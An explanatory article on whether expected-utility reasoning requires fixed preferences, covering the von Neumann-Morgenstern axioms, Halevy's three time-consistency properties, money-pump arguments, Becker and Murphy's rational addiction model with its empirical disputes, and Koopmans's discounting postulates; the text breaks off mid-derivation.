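# Time-varying and discontinuous utility functions: must preferences stay fixed for expected-utility reasoning to apply?

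## What expected-utility theory assumes about time

Expected-utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice for an agent that is uncertain what its options will lead to. Economists use it to study consumer choice and the demand for insurance, and many philosophers treat it as an account of what makes a person's preferences coherent. Its central rule is to prefer the option with the highest average utility, weighting each possible result by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known form in 1944, which concerns a choice at a single moment. Over a lifetime, however, people's tastes vary with the seasons and sometimes change permanently, either slowly or overnight. The phrase "time-varying utility function" covers both seasonal variation and permanent change, which place very different demands on the theory.

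### Lotteries and the four axioms

An outcome is anything an option may lead to that matters to the agent. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each: a bus that reaches the office on time nine days out of ten is a lottery between arriving on time and arriving late. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from an agent's preferences among lotteries and asked when numbers can represent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the four conditions, or axioms, that they arrived at:

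- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when the same chance of some third outcome C dilutes both.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

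Someone who prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, violates the independence axiom, because the second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed in. The continuity axiom rules out outcomes so terrible that no chance of them, however small, is worth a modest gain. Many people who believe they would never risk death for $10 would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Continuity concerns gradual changes in probability, so it allows preferences to change suddenly at some date.

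If an agent's preferences among lotteries over a finite set of outcomes satisfy all four axioms, and only then, there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each outcome o so that the agent always prefers the lottery L with the higher expected utility:

EU(L) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

Here p(o) is the probability of o in L, and the sum runs over all the outcomes.

A holiday example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how utilities are derived from preferences. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, and the ranking of lotteries stays the same. In general, two utility functions u and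 u′ represent the same preferences if and only if u′ = a·u + b, with a positive.

A utility function can therefore change without any change in preferences. Suppose the traveller's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 3/4 and 1 until midnight, and 1, 4 and 5 afterwards. The utilities jump at midnight, but the preferences they represent stay the same. Thoma notes in *Decision Theory*, a handbook chapter, that rescaling preserves the ratios between differences in utility. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three quarters of the step from Amsterdam to Cardiff. A real change of preference has to alter such a ratio or the order of the outcomes. For example, the traveller's preferences would change if they came to find Bangkok only as good as an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam.

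How much a uniform rescaling of utility could mean depends on what utility is. Thoma distinguishes theorists such as the statistician Leonard Savage, who regard the numbers as a convenient way to represent preferences, from those who take utility to measure the strength of a person's desires. If the numbers only represent preferences, doubling them all changes nothing about the person. If they measure desire, a person could come to want everything twice as much, but her choices among lotteries would stay the same. Because preferences don't fix the scale, it is also hard to compare two utility functions. Even if two people rank all lotteries alike, their preferences don't determine which of them gains more from a trip to Cardiff. It is just as hard to compare one person's utility functions in March and October.

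### One ranking at one moment

Each of the four axioms is a condition on a single set of preferences, without reference to time, and the theorem supplies a single utility function for that set. To include time, we can give the agent a separate preference ranking at each time t. If the March and October rankings each satisfy the axioms, each has a utility function, but the axioms do not constrain how the two rankings relate. An agent may prefer A to B on Monday, B to C on Tuesday and C to A on Wednesday without violating transitivity, which rules out such a cycle only within one ranking.

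The best-known defence of the axioms, the money-pump argument, does not connect them either. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when it is offered, that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example set in 1955, involving a university dean and a job candidate. The candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but prefers the assistant post, with its higher pay, to the full professorship. He starts with an offer of the full professorship. He pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 more to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. He ends with the same offer he started with and $60 less.

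A candidate who knew the whole scheme in advance could refuse one of these trades, so Gustafsson constructs other pumps that work against agents with foresight. He claims to have compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. But *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes throughout that "agents do not revise their preferences during the decision problem". A candidate who cares most about rank on Monday and most about salary on Tuesday may also lose money to the dean, but her ranking isn't cyclic on either day, so the case against cyclic rankings does not apply to her.

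Time can also enter through the outcomes. Savage, as Thoma reports, wanted the description of an outcome to cover everything that might happen to the person. The widest such outcome is a history, a complete course of events that includes what happens at each date. A fixed ranking of histories can favor very different things at different dates. For example, a runner may want to rest in the week before a race and train hard in every other week. Her desire for rest changes from week to week, but the same ranking of whole years can explain it in both March and October. Her ranking itself has changed if she has lost interest in racing by October and now puts last the year she put first in March.

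To tell which has happened, one has to ask the agent to compare the same two dated histories at two different times. Observing that the agent trains on one day and rests on another is not enough to tell.

Thoma discusses a problem with describing outcomes this finely. If theorists may split outcomes however they like, they can explain away any incoherence. Someone who prefers b to a, c to b and a to c seems to violate transitivity, but a theorist can say that the first a and the second a are different outcomes. The philosopher John Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other. Rest before a race and rest after it clearly count as different under this rule.

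### Weights for delay

Economists often assume that the utility of a history splits by date. The contribution of one date is its period utility, v, and a discount function D gives the weight of period utility according to its delay. If x₀ happens now, x₁ one period from now, x₂ two periods from now and so on, the history has the utility

U = D(0)·v(x₀) + D(1)·v(x₁) + D(2)·v(x₂) + …

where D(0) = 1. Discounting is exponential if each further period of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion. In symbols, D(d) = δᵈ, where d is the delay and δ, the discount factor, is a constant between 0 and 1. With a weekly factor of 0.99, a payment four weeks away has a weight of about 0.961 and a payment five weeks away about 0.951, which is 99 per cent of 0.961.

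Suppose the agent keeps discounting by a factor of 0.99 per week. After a week, every remaining payment is a week closer, so its weight has grown by a factor of 1/0.99. Because all the weights have grown by the same factor, the agent's ranking of future payments stays the same. With a different discount function, or a factor that changes from week to week, the ranking may change.

### Three ways for preferences to stay the same

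"The same preferences over time" can mean several things. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three of them as groundwork for an experiment with students. The options are dated payments, where (x, r) means x dollars at time r. At each evaluation date t, the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of these payments, and ~ₜ means "exactly as good as" in that ranking. Under each of the three properties, (x, t+a) ~ₜ (y, t+b) is equivalent to a second statement, for all evaluation dates t and s, amounts x and y, and delays a and b.

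| Property | In words | (x, t+a) ~ₜ (y, t+b) if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | At a single evaluation date, delaying both options equally never changes which is preferred | (x, s+a) ~ₜ (y, s+b) |
| Time invariance | Options at the same delays rank the same way whatever the evaluation date | (x, s+a) ~ₛ (y, s+b) |
| Time consistency | The same dated options rank the same way at every evaluation date | (x, t+a) ~ₛ (y, t+b) |

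Stationarity requires that preferences between dated payments stay the same when all the payments shift by the same amount of time and the evaluation date is fixed. Time consistency requires that they stay the same when the evaluation date changes but the payment dates do not. Time invariance requires that they stay the same when the payments and the evaluation date shift together, so preferences depend only on how long after the evaluation date each payment arrives. Halevy defines these properties using indifference, but "at least as good as" would work equally well.

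Halevy proves that any two of the properties imply the third. Each of the three cases starts from (x, t+a) ~ₜ (y, t+b) and takes two steps.

1. Stationarity and time invariance imply time consistency. By time invariance, the starting statement holds if and only if (x, s+a) ~ₛ (y, s+b). By stationarity of the ranking at s, that holds if and only if (x, t+a) ~ₛ (y, t+b).
2. Stationarity and time consistency imply time invariance. By time consistency, the starting statement holds if and only if (x, t+a) ~ₛ (y, t+b). By stationarity of the ranking at s, that holds if and only if (x, s+a) ~ₛ (y, s+b).
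3. Time consistency and time invariance imply stationarity. By time invariance, the starting statement holds if and only if (x, s+a) ~ₛ (y, s+b). By time consistency, that holds if and only if (x, s+a) ~ₜ (y, s+b).

An agent with time-invariant preferences is therefore time consistent if and only if its preferences are stationary. According to Halevy, most researchers had assumed time invariance without stating it, and so had looked only to failures of stationarity to explain inconsistent choices.

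No single property implies another, as the following three hypothetical people show. For simplicity, suppose a dollar is one unit of period utility and each person ranks lotteries over dated payments by the expected number of dollars after weighting. All three then satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms at every date.

Suppose someone always gives immediate money a weight of 1 and money at any later date a weight of 0.8. This is a simple form of present bias, which is extra weight on what is immediate. Offered $100 now or $110 in a week, he takes the $100, because the $110 is worth $88 to him. Offered $100 in four weeks or $110 in five, he prefers the $110, by $88 to $80. Delaying both payments by four weeks reverses his choice, so his preferences are not stationary. Four weeks later the $100 is immediate and he takes it, so he is not time consistent either. His preferences are still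 time invariant, because he gives the same answer to "now or in a week?" whenever he is asked.

A woman who always values December payments double, and does not otherwise mind waiting, has preferences that are time consistent but neither stationary nor time invariant. In September she prefers $60 in December to $100 in November, because the $60 counts as $120, and she will still prefer it in October and November. Her preferences are not stationary, because if both payments are moved a month earlier, to $60 in November and $100 in October, she prefers the $100. They are not time invariant, because in September she picks $60 in three months over $100 in two, but in August, offered the same amounts at the same delays, she picks the $100. Her ranking of histories stays the same throughout.

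The remaining case is someone whose weekly discount factor is 0.99 in week 0 and 0.95 in week 4. In week 0 she compares $100 in week 4 with $103 in week 5. The first four weeks of delay reduce both payments by the same proportion, so only the extra week matters. Discounted for that week, the $103 is worth $101.97, so she prefers it to the $100. In week 4 the $103 is worth only $97.85, so she takes the $100. Her preferences are therefore not time consistent. They are not time invariant either, because in week 0 she would have waited a week for the extra $3 and in week 4 she will not. They are still stationary, because her choice on each occasion doesn't depend on how far off the two payments are. In week 0 she always accepts an extra week's delay for $3 more on $100, and in week 4 she always refuses. She discounts exponentially on both occasions, so exponential discounting makes an agent time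 consistent only if the discount factor stays the same.

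## Weekend shirts and cigarettes: varying tastes under one utility function

The woman who counts December payments double wants different things in different months, but her ranking of histories never changes. That is harder to say of someone who keeps paying to reverse her last purchase, or of an addict, who seems to acquire new preferences with every dose. Theorists have described both with a single fixed utility function. This works well for the person reversing her purchases, but economists still dispute it for the addict.

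### Paying for the right shirt

fbacus, a commenter in an online debate about decision theory, imagines preferring a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays. A woman with these tastes pays $1 every Saturday to swap her red shirt for a green one, and another $1 every Monday to swap back. After a year she has spent $104 and owns the shirt she started with. An observer who saw only the swaps might take her for a money pump.

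Suppose that wearing the right color is worth $2 a day more to her than wearing the wrong one. On Saturday she pays $1 for something worth $2, so the swap has gained her $1 by the evening, and Sunday brings another $2 at no further cost. Monday's swap also gains her $1 by the end of its first day. One utility function over histories describes all of this:

U(h) = 2 × (days in h on which she wears the right color) − (dollars she pays in h)

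The right color is green on Saturdays and Sundays and red on the other five days. A week with both swaps has a utility of 7 × 2 − 2 = 12. A week entirely in red has a utility of 10, and a week entirely in green has a utility of 4. She ranks these three weeks in the same order on Tuesdays and Saturdays. The days of the week are part of the outcomes, and the function does not change on Saturdays.

Comparing whole histories is safer than comparing single swaps. Suppose instead that the right color were worth $2 for the whole weekend and $2 for the whole working week. Each swap would still look $1 better than wearing the wrong shirt until the next swap day. But skipping Saturday's swap would also make Monday's unnecessary and save a second dollar, so a week with two swaps would be as good as a week in red.

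The economist Peter Hammond proved a general result about tastes of this kind in 1976. His abstract appears in the University of Warwick's list of his papers, *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*. He considers a consumer whose tastes fluctuate over short periods without a lasting trend. If the consumer predicts the fluctuations and prices stay constant, total purchases, with later ones discounted, maximize a fixed long-period utility function. If the consumer doesn't foresee some of the fluctuations, average purchases generally maximize such a function only if the consumer always spends an extra dollar on the same mix of goods, whatever their current tastes.

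### Trading tickets for next Monday

The woman becomes a real money pump if her preferences about a single day are cyclic. In fbacus's version she still prefers red to green on a weekday, but she also prefers yellow to red and green to yellow. She holds a ticket for a red shirt next Monday, and a dealer offers her three trades:

1. She trades the red ticket for a yellow one.
2. She trades the yellow ticket for a green one.
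3. She pays $1 to trade the green ticket for a red one.

She now has the ticket she started with and $1 less. If she cares only about which color she wears on which day and about having more money, she considers this worse than not trading. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to assign yellow a higher number than red, green a higher number than yellow, and red a higher number than green.

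The weekend swaps involve no such cycle, because green on Saturday and red on Monday are different outcomes and she can like both. *Money pumping*, a forum post on the axioms, defines a strong money pump as one that returns both parties to exactly the situation they started from, so that the trades can begin again. The ticket trades are a strong pump, and the dealer can collect a dollar a round until Monday. The weekend swaps are not, because when the woman swaps back to red, she has already had the weekend in green that she paid for.

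If she knows about all three offers in advance, she can avoid losing money. She can predict that if she accepts the green ticket, she will then pay for the red one and end up with red and $1 less. She would rather have yellow, so she stops after the first trade. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson reorders the offers to exploit people with this kind of foresight. Applied to the tickets, his "upfront" money pump starts with the dealer asking for $1 to let her keep her red ticket and make no more offers. If she refuses, he will offer her a green ticket for the red one, and if she refuses that too, a yellow one.

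She works backwards from the last offer, where she would take the yellow ticket because she prefers yellow to red. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between green and yellow, and she would take green. That makes the first offer a choice between a green ticket and a red ticket with $1 less. She pays as long as the difference between red and green is worth more than a dollar to her. She could have kept the red ticket without paying by refusing all three offers.

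A common weakness of this kind of backward reasoning is that it may require people to trust that they will choose rationally later, even after they have chosen irrationally. Gustafsson's upfront pump doesn't need that assumption, because the first choice that the reasoning recommends also ends the game. The agent only has to be rational, and expect to be, at points she can reach without choosing irrationally.

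A critic may object that she could not have kept the red ticket without paying, since she cannot make her later self refuse the other offers. Gustafsson accepts that paying is rational in her position. He instead criticizes her cyclic preferences, which are why she can't rely on her later self.

### What the argument takes for granted

Both pumps assume that her preferences stay the same while she trades. Several philosophers have objected that people must be free to revise their preferences, and Gustafsson agrees that doing so doesn't seem irrational. But he replies that if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to avoid losing money, the argument against them has succeeded.

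In the comments on *Money pumping*, a reader complained that the post ignored that utilities can change. The author replied that he had left such changes out to get rigorous results, and that anyone whose utilities change "for no valid reason" is completely open to money pumps. His reply covers someone who starts with cyclic preferences and drops them, but not someone like the job candidate whose priorities change between Monday and Tuesday.

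The pumps also depend on how finely her preferences distinguish outcomes. According to fbacus, she must still prefer a slightly worse version of the red ticket to the green one, or she would never pay. Her preferences must also be coarse enough that the trades she has already made do not affect what she wants next. If she enjoyed trading, a red ticket after three trades would be better than a red ticket after none, and a dollar might be a fair price for that enjoyment.

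It can be hard to tell a loss from a purchase of this sort. The forum post describes someone who becomes nervous about uncertainty and pays to end it. One can say that this person has lost money to a money pump or has bought relief from worry. According to the post, most people feel at the time that they are buying a service, but feel afterwards that someone has exploited them, especially if it happens repeatedly.

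### Whether every utility function is static

The shirt example helps with a dispute on another online forum. One participant asserted without proof that every utility function satisfying the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms is static. Another replied that people change slightly from moment to moment and can change a lot in a year, so the same person must have different utility functions at different times.

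The first participant is right about any one function over histories, which gives each history a single number and so cannot change over time. But people's rankings can change from one year to the next, so the second participant is right about them. If the woman stops caring about colors in June, U remains the same function but no longer represents her preferences.

### Whether a utility function over histories can explain anything

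If outcomes are whole histories, any behavior maximizes some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the history of everything the agent did, in order, and 0 to every other history. This works even for someone who pays a dollar to go from A to B to C and back to A, again and again. fbacus accepts that an agent who is content with this cycle likes a strange history, and that standard decision theory does not count it as irrational.

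The same trick offers a way out of the upfront money pump. The woman could say that she generally prefers a red ticket with $1 less to a green one, but not when she could have kept the red ticket for free. At the first offer she can keep it for free, so she refuses to pay. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson limits this kind of splitting by treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. He thinks rationality does require indifference between the two kinds of red ticket, because missing a free alternative is no reason to value the ticket less.

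This is close to Broome's rule, which counts two outcomes as different only if an agent may rationally prefer one to the other. The two rules differ when outcomes are so different that rationality might forbid both preference and indifference between them. Broome's rule would count such outcomes as the same, which Gustafsson finds implausible, while Gustafsson's rule would count them as different.

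fbacus answers the objection without a rule about what it is rational to care about. In practice people are indifferent to nearly every detail of the history of the universe. The useful outcomes are therefore large sets of histories, such as all those in which the woman wears red next Monday and has $1,000. Given outcomes like these, cyclic preferences do lose money. Even an agent that likes going round the A-B-C cycle could face a choice about which cycles to go through next month, and a dealer could exploit it if its preferences about that were cyclic.

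On either answer, the axioms rule out very little without a further claim about which features of a history matter, whether as a requirement of reason or as a fact about the agent. For the woman with the two shirts, that claim makes U easy to test. U predicts that she will refuse to swap red for green on a Wednesday. It also predicts that she will pay at most $3 for the swap on a Saturday, because a green weekend is worth $4 to her and she will have to spend $1 on Monday to get back to red. The function that gives a utility of 1 to whatever she did can't be tested this way, because it can't be specified until she has acted.

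### Smoking as an investment

Just as the woman values a shirt differently depending on the day of the week, a smoker values a cigarette differently depending on what she has smoked before. Someone who has smoked a pack a day for years may want the next cigarette far more than a beginner does, but smoking need not have changed her utility function. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, show how one fixed function can cover both people. They claim that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that they involve a consistent plan to maximize utility over time.

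In their model, a person at time t smokes an amount c(t) and carries a stock S(t), which measures the lasting effects of past smoking. In a simple version the stock changes at the rate

dS/dt = c(t) − k·S(t)

Smoking adds to the stock, and the effects of past smoking wear off at the rate k. If we leave out everything else she consumes, the person chooses a lifetime of smoking to maximize

U = ∫ e^(−σt) · u(c(t), S(t)) dt

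within her budget. Here u is period utility and σ is a constant rate of discounting, so this is exponential discounting in continuous time. Utility splits by date only because the description of each date includes the stock. As Becker and Murphy point out, it does not split by date if the description lists only what the person consumes.

The stock makes any given amount of smoking less satisfying to a smoker, which addiction researchers call tolerance. It also raises the extra utility she gets from one more cigarette, because going without becomes worse. This second effect is why she wants to smoke more after years of smoking, even though smoking leaves her worse off than it once did.

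Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if smoking more now leads her to smoke more later. A stronger desire to smoke isn't sufficient, because a person who looks ahead also takes account of the harm that each cigarette will do later, and this harm increases as the stock grows. They solve a version of the model with quadratic functions, in which she is potentially addicted if and only if

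(σ + 2k) · α_cS > −α_SS

The coefficient α_cS measures how much a larger stock raises the extra value of smoking, and −α_SS measures how quickly the damage from additional stock grows. Both include effects on earnings as well as on utility. People meet the condition more easily if they discount the future heavily or if the effects of smoking wear off quickly for them, so cigarettes may be addictive for one person but not for another.

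### A two-year example

Suppose a woman who has never smoked decides for each of two years whether to smoke. Her stock is 0 in the first year. In the second year it is 1 if she smoked in the first and 0 if she did not. Before she pays for the cigarettes, a year's utility is

u(c, S) = 6c + 4cS − 5S

where c is 1 if she smokes that year and 0 if she does not. A year's smoking adds 6 to the utility of someone with no stock and 10 to that of someone who smoked the year before. A year of smoking is nevertheless less pleasant the second time, with a utility of 10 − 5 = 5 instead of 6. A year's cigarettes cost 3 units of utility, and she does not discount. The last two columns show what happens if the price in the second year is 9.

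| She smokes in | Year 1 | Year 2 at price 3 | Total | Year 2 at price 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 1 only | 3 | −5 | −2 | −5 | −2 |
| Year 2 only | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Both years | 3 | 2 | 5 | −4 | −1 |

At a constant price of 3, her best plan is to smoke in both years. She still wants to follow it when the second year comes, so the plan is time consistent even though her desire for cigarettes has grown. In the second year, smoking gives her 2 and stopping gives her −5, a difference of 7. In the first year, smoking in both years was also better than smoking only in the first by 7, because the first year contributes the same 3 to both plans. Discounting the second year by a constant factor would shrink this first-year difference but would not change its sign.

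If she knows from the start that the price will rise to 9, her best plan is never to smoke, even in the first year, when the price has not changed. But if the rise surprises her after a year of smoking, she continues, because smoking at the higher price gives her −4 and stopping gives her −5. Someone with the same utility function who had not smoked in the first year would not start at that price.

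### Sudden changes in behavior

A fixed utility function can also produce sudden changes in behavior. Becker and Murphy's theory implies that strong addictions end only when the addict stops all at once, or "cold turkey". When the link between past and present smoking is strong enough, the best level of smoking jumps at a critical level of the stock. The stock grows if it starts just above that level, because the person smokes more than enough to replace what wears off, and shrinks if it starts just below, because she smokes too little. A small change in circumstances can therefore greatly change how much she smokes without changing how she ranks histories.

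Temporary events can have permanent effects for the same reason. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who used drugs under the stress of the Vietnam War. In the model, a soldier may build up enough stock during the war to stay addicted after the stress ends, even though he would have given up drugs if he had never gone. Most addicted veterans stopped when they came home, but many did not, and others became dependent on alcohol instead.

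The theory sets no upper limit on the discount rate σ, so even a person who ignores the future completely counts as formally rational. Becker and Murphy themselves ask whether such a person should be called rational.

### An addict whose ranking changes

Hammond described a different kind of addict in another 1976 paper, *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice*. His potential addict can avoid a drug, take it for a while and stop, or take it and continue. Before he starts, he ranks taking it for a while first, avoiding it second and continuing last. Once he has started, he prefers continuing to stopping.

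In both years of the two-year example, the woman prefers smoking throughout to smoking only in the first year. Hammond's addict reverses his ranking of the same two histories. At first he prefers stopping to continuing, but later he prefers continuing. No single utility function over histories can represent both of his rankings, however it accounts for the effects of past consumption. He never starts the drug if he foresees this change, but otherwise he starts it intending to stop and becomes addicted.

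Hammond's abstract on the University of Warwick page covers changes of taste that come from outside and changes caused by a person's own choices. He found that, under special assumptions, a person's choices correspond to a single preference relation if and only if foresight makes no difference to those choices. In a review of this literature, *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito points out that Hammond's analysis, like earlier work, left out risk. Hammond added risk only in papers from 1988 onwards, so the potential addict example does not yet involve expected utility.

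The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks real addicts often resemble Hammond's. In *Dangers of Willpower*, he observes that a person who always maximizes a fixed utility function cannot dread something he expects to do and then regret. Such a person also has no reason to restrict his own future choices by buying disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink alcohol. Ainslie thinks the conventional theory can explain how an inexperienced user becomes addicted and why an experienced one might prefer drugs to sobriety without any doubts, but not an addict's conflict with himself.

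Becker and Murphy respond to a related complaint, that their model makes addicts happy. They argue that people often become addicted because of events that make them unhappy, such as a divorce or a death, and would be even unhappier if someone kept the drug from them. This explains how a rational addict can be miserable, but not why he would pay to put the drug out of his own reach. Becker and Murphy contrast their theory, in which present and future behavior belong to one consistent plan, with theories in which one side of a person joins Alcoholics Anonymous to control the other.

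### What cigarette sales can show

A smoker who follows Becker and Murphy's plan responds to news about the future. They cited as early evidence an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34 per cent in the 11 years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, in 1964. Smoking also fell by over a third among men aged 21 to 24 between 1964 and 1975, although most of the harm to them lay decades ahead. These figures are evidence that smokers don't ignore the future. They are weaker evidence for a fixed ranking, because someone with present bias also cares about future health but gives it less weight.

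Prices allow a more direct test. If smoking now makes smoking later more attractive, a person who expects cigarettes to become expensive should cut down before the price rises, as the woman in the two-year example does. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, used sales and prices across the US states from 1955 to 1985 to test whether cigarette consumption in one year depended on prices in the years before and after it. Their results tended to support the theory, since consumption was lower in years when the next year's prices were higher.

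They also estimated the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. The long-run elasticity was almost twice the short-run one. In the theory, a permanent price rise reduces smoking a little at first, which gradually lowers the stock, and the lower stock reduces smoking further. An increase in the federal cigarette tax would therefore raise considerably less extra revenue in the long run than at first. A smoker who never thought about the future would also adjust slowly as her stock declined, so the response to future prices is better evidence of planning.

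That response is also the most disputed part of the evidence. Gruber and Köszegi point out in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001) that smokers could rarely have known about the price rises a year in advance. Legislatures passed only 8 of the 160 changes in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year before they took effect. The sales figures record deliveries from wholesalers to retailers, so they may rise before an expected price increase if people stock up. There is also a simpler explanation for the pattern. If prices rose gradually in the states where smoking was falling fastest, high prices next year would go together with low smoking this year even if nobody looked ahead.

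When Gruber and Köszegi repeated the analysis for the original period using taxes instead of prices, the effect of next year's tax had the wrong sign. Allowing each state its own trend over time also reversed the result. In the abstract of an earlier version of *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, they call the results of previous studies "very fragile".

The economists Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the same kind of test to milk, and the results made milk look addictive. Hardly anyone believes it is, so a positive result for cigarettes is not enough to show that smokers plan their addiction rationally. Milk consumption is similar from one year to the next for many reasons unrelated to the accumulated effects of past consumption, and in a test on yearly totals this similarity can look like foresight.

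Gruber and Köszegi designed a test that avoids several of these problems. They looked at the months between a state passing a tax increase and the increase taking effect, when smokers could know about the higher price but did not yet pay it. Because sales figures include stockpiling, they used birth certificates, which in most states have recorded since 1989 whether and how much mothers smoke. With about 4 million births a year, they could estimate smoking by state and month. Smoking fell after the announcement, before the price went up. New mothers are not typical smokers, but this is much better evidence of foresight than the annual sales data.

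Foresight does not imply time consistency, however. Gruber and Köszegi built a second model that keeps the stock of past smoking but replaces exponential discounting with present bias. A smoker in this model also cuts down when she learns that cigarettes will become more expensive, and her response is so similar to that in the first model that their data could not distinguish the two. They therefore turned to other evidence, including the many smokers who say they want to quit but fail, and the demand for self-control devices.

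The two models imply very different cigarette taxes. If smokers follow a consistent plan, a government should tax cigarettes only for the harm smokers do to others. If smokers are time inconsistent, Gruber and Köszegi argue, the tax should also reflect the harm they do to themselves. They put this harm at about $30 a pack, roughly 100 times the estimated harm to others. In their simulations, even modest time inconsistency can raise the best tax by at least $1 a pack.

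## Consumption plans without end: stationarity and continuity as axioms

Becker and Murphy assumed, rather than derived, their smoker's constant discount rate. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived discounting from conditions on how an agent ranks infinite streams of consumption, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived expected utility from conditions on how an agent ranks lotteries. Koopmans's conditions apply to the agent's ranking at one date and don't determine what the agent will prefer later. Consistency over time requires much less than a constant discount rate.

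### A formula for measuring utility

Exponential discounting entered modern economics in 1937, in an article by Paul Samuelson that was mainly about something else. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson wanted to measure how much utility people get from income, and used choices over time as a means to that end. He imagined a person who receives a sum of money, spends it gradually until date T, and earns interest at a rate r on whatever is left. He supposed that she maximizes

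J = ∫ e^(−πt) · u(x(t)) dt

where x(t) is her rate of spending at time t and π is a constant discount rate. Under her best plan, she cannot gain by moving a dollar from one date to another, which implies

u′(x(t)) = λ · e^((π − r)t)

Here u′ is marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more spending, and λ is a constant. An observer who knows π and r can work out the shape of u from her spending. If interest is 5 per cent, her discount rate is 2 per cent, and her spending grows by 3 per cent a year, then her marginal utility must fall by 3 per cent a year. Marginal utility is therefore inversely proportional to spending, so u is a logarithm.

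Samuelson noticed that a person who maximizes an integral of discounted utility would make the same choices if she discounted from each new present instead of from the start. But he thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize such an integral. One reason was that it makes satisfaction at each moment depend only on consumption at that moment. As Fievet observes, a diner may value the first course differently if there is a second. Samuelson was proposing a way to measure utility, and he gave no argument that a rational person must follow the formula.

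### Koopmans's five postulates

Koopmans started from an agent's ranking of streams (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), where xₜ is consumption in period t and the periods never end. The agent could be a household or a planner who chooses for all future generations. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists his five postulates about the utility U of a stream:

- Continuity: small changes in consumption make only small differences to U. A change counts as small if the largest gap between the two streams at any date is small.
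- Sensitivity: some change in the first period alone makes a difference to U.
- Separability: which first-period consumption is better does not depend on what follows, and which future is better does not depend on the first period.
- Stationarity: if the agent prefers one stream to another, she still does when both start a period later and the same consumption fills the gap, and vice versa.
- Best and worst: some stream is at least as good as every other, and some stream is at least as bad.

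According to its abstract, *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) shows that simple postulates such as stationarity and continuity imply impatience for at least some broad classes of consumption streams. For those streams, we don't have to assume impatience as a separate fact about human taste.

The postulates also give U a recursive form. By separability, first-period consumption affects U only through its own utility, u(x₁), and the rest of the stream affects U only through how good it is as a future. By stationarity, the agent ranks futures in the same way as whole streams, so U itself measures how good they are. Therefore

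U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …))

where V increases in both of its arguments.

The recursion does not yet imply a constant discount factor. Suppose that u always lies between 0 and 1 and that

V(u, U) = u + (0.9 − 0.1u) · U

This agent gives the future a weight of 0.9 when her current utility is 0, and 0.8 when it is 1. Her preferences satisfy all five postulates, but how she trades one period against the next depends on what comes afterwards. Suppose she can choose between utilities of 0 then 1 in the first two periods, or 0.85 then 0. If every later period has utility 0, she prefers 0 then 1, with a total value of 0.90 against 0.85. If every later period has utility 1, she prefers 0.85 then 0, with a total value of 4.52 against 4.50.

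*Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) excludes such cases with an axiom called initial-tradeoff independence. It requires that preferences over consumption in the first two periods do not depend on later consumption when both plans share the same later consumption. Together with stationarity and some technical conditions, this axiom implies that U can be written as a sum.

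### From a sum to a constant factor

Suppose, then, that the agent ranks streams by a sum with a possibly different period utility for each date:

U = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃) + …

Stationarity forces all these period utilities to be versions of the same function:

1. Put the same consumption a in front of a stream, so that everything else happens one period later. Its utility is now u₁(a) + u₂(x₁) + u₃(x₂) + …
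2. When the agent compares two streams that both begin with a, the term u₁(a) cancels. She therefore ranks them by u₂(x₁) + u₃(x₂) + …
3. By stationarity, she ranks them as she did before the delay. The sums u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … and u₂(x₁) + u₃(x₂) + … therefore represent the same ranking.
4. Two sums represent the same ranking only if each term in one is a positive multiple of the matching term in the other, plus a constant, with the same multiple throughout. Therefore uₜ₊₁ = b · uₜ + kₜ, where b is the same for every t.
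5. Applying this repeatedly gives uₜ = bᵗ⁻¹ · u₁ plus a constant. The constants are the same for every stream, so they can be dropped.

Writing u for u₁, we get

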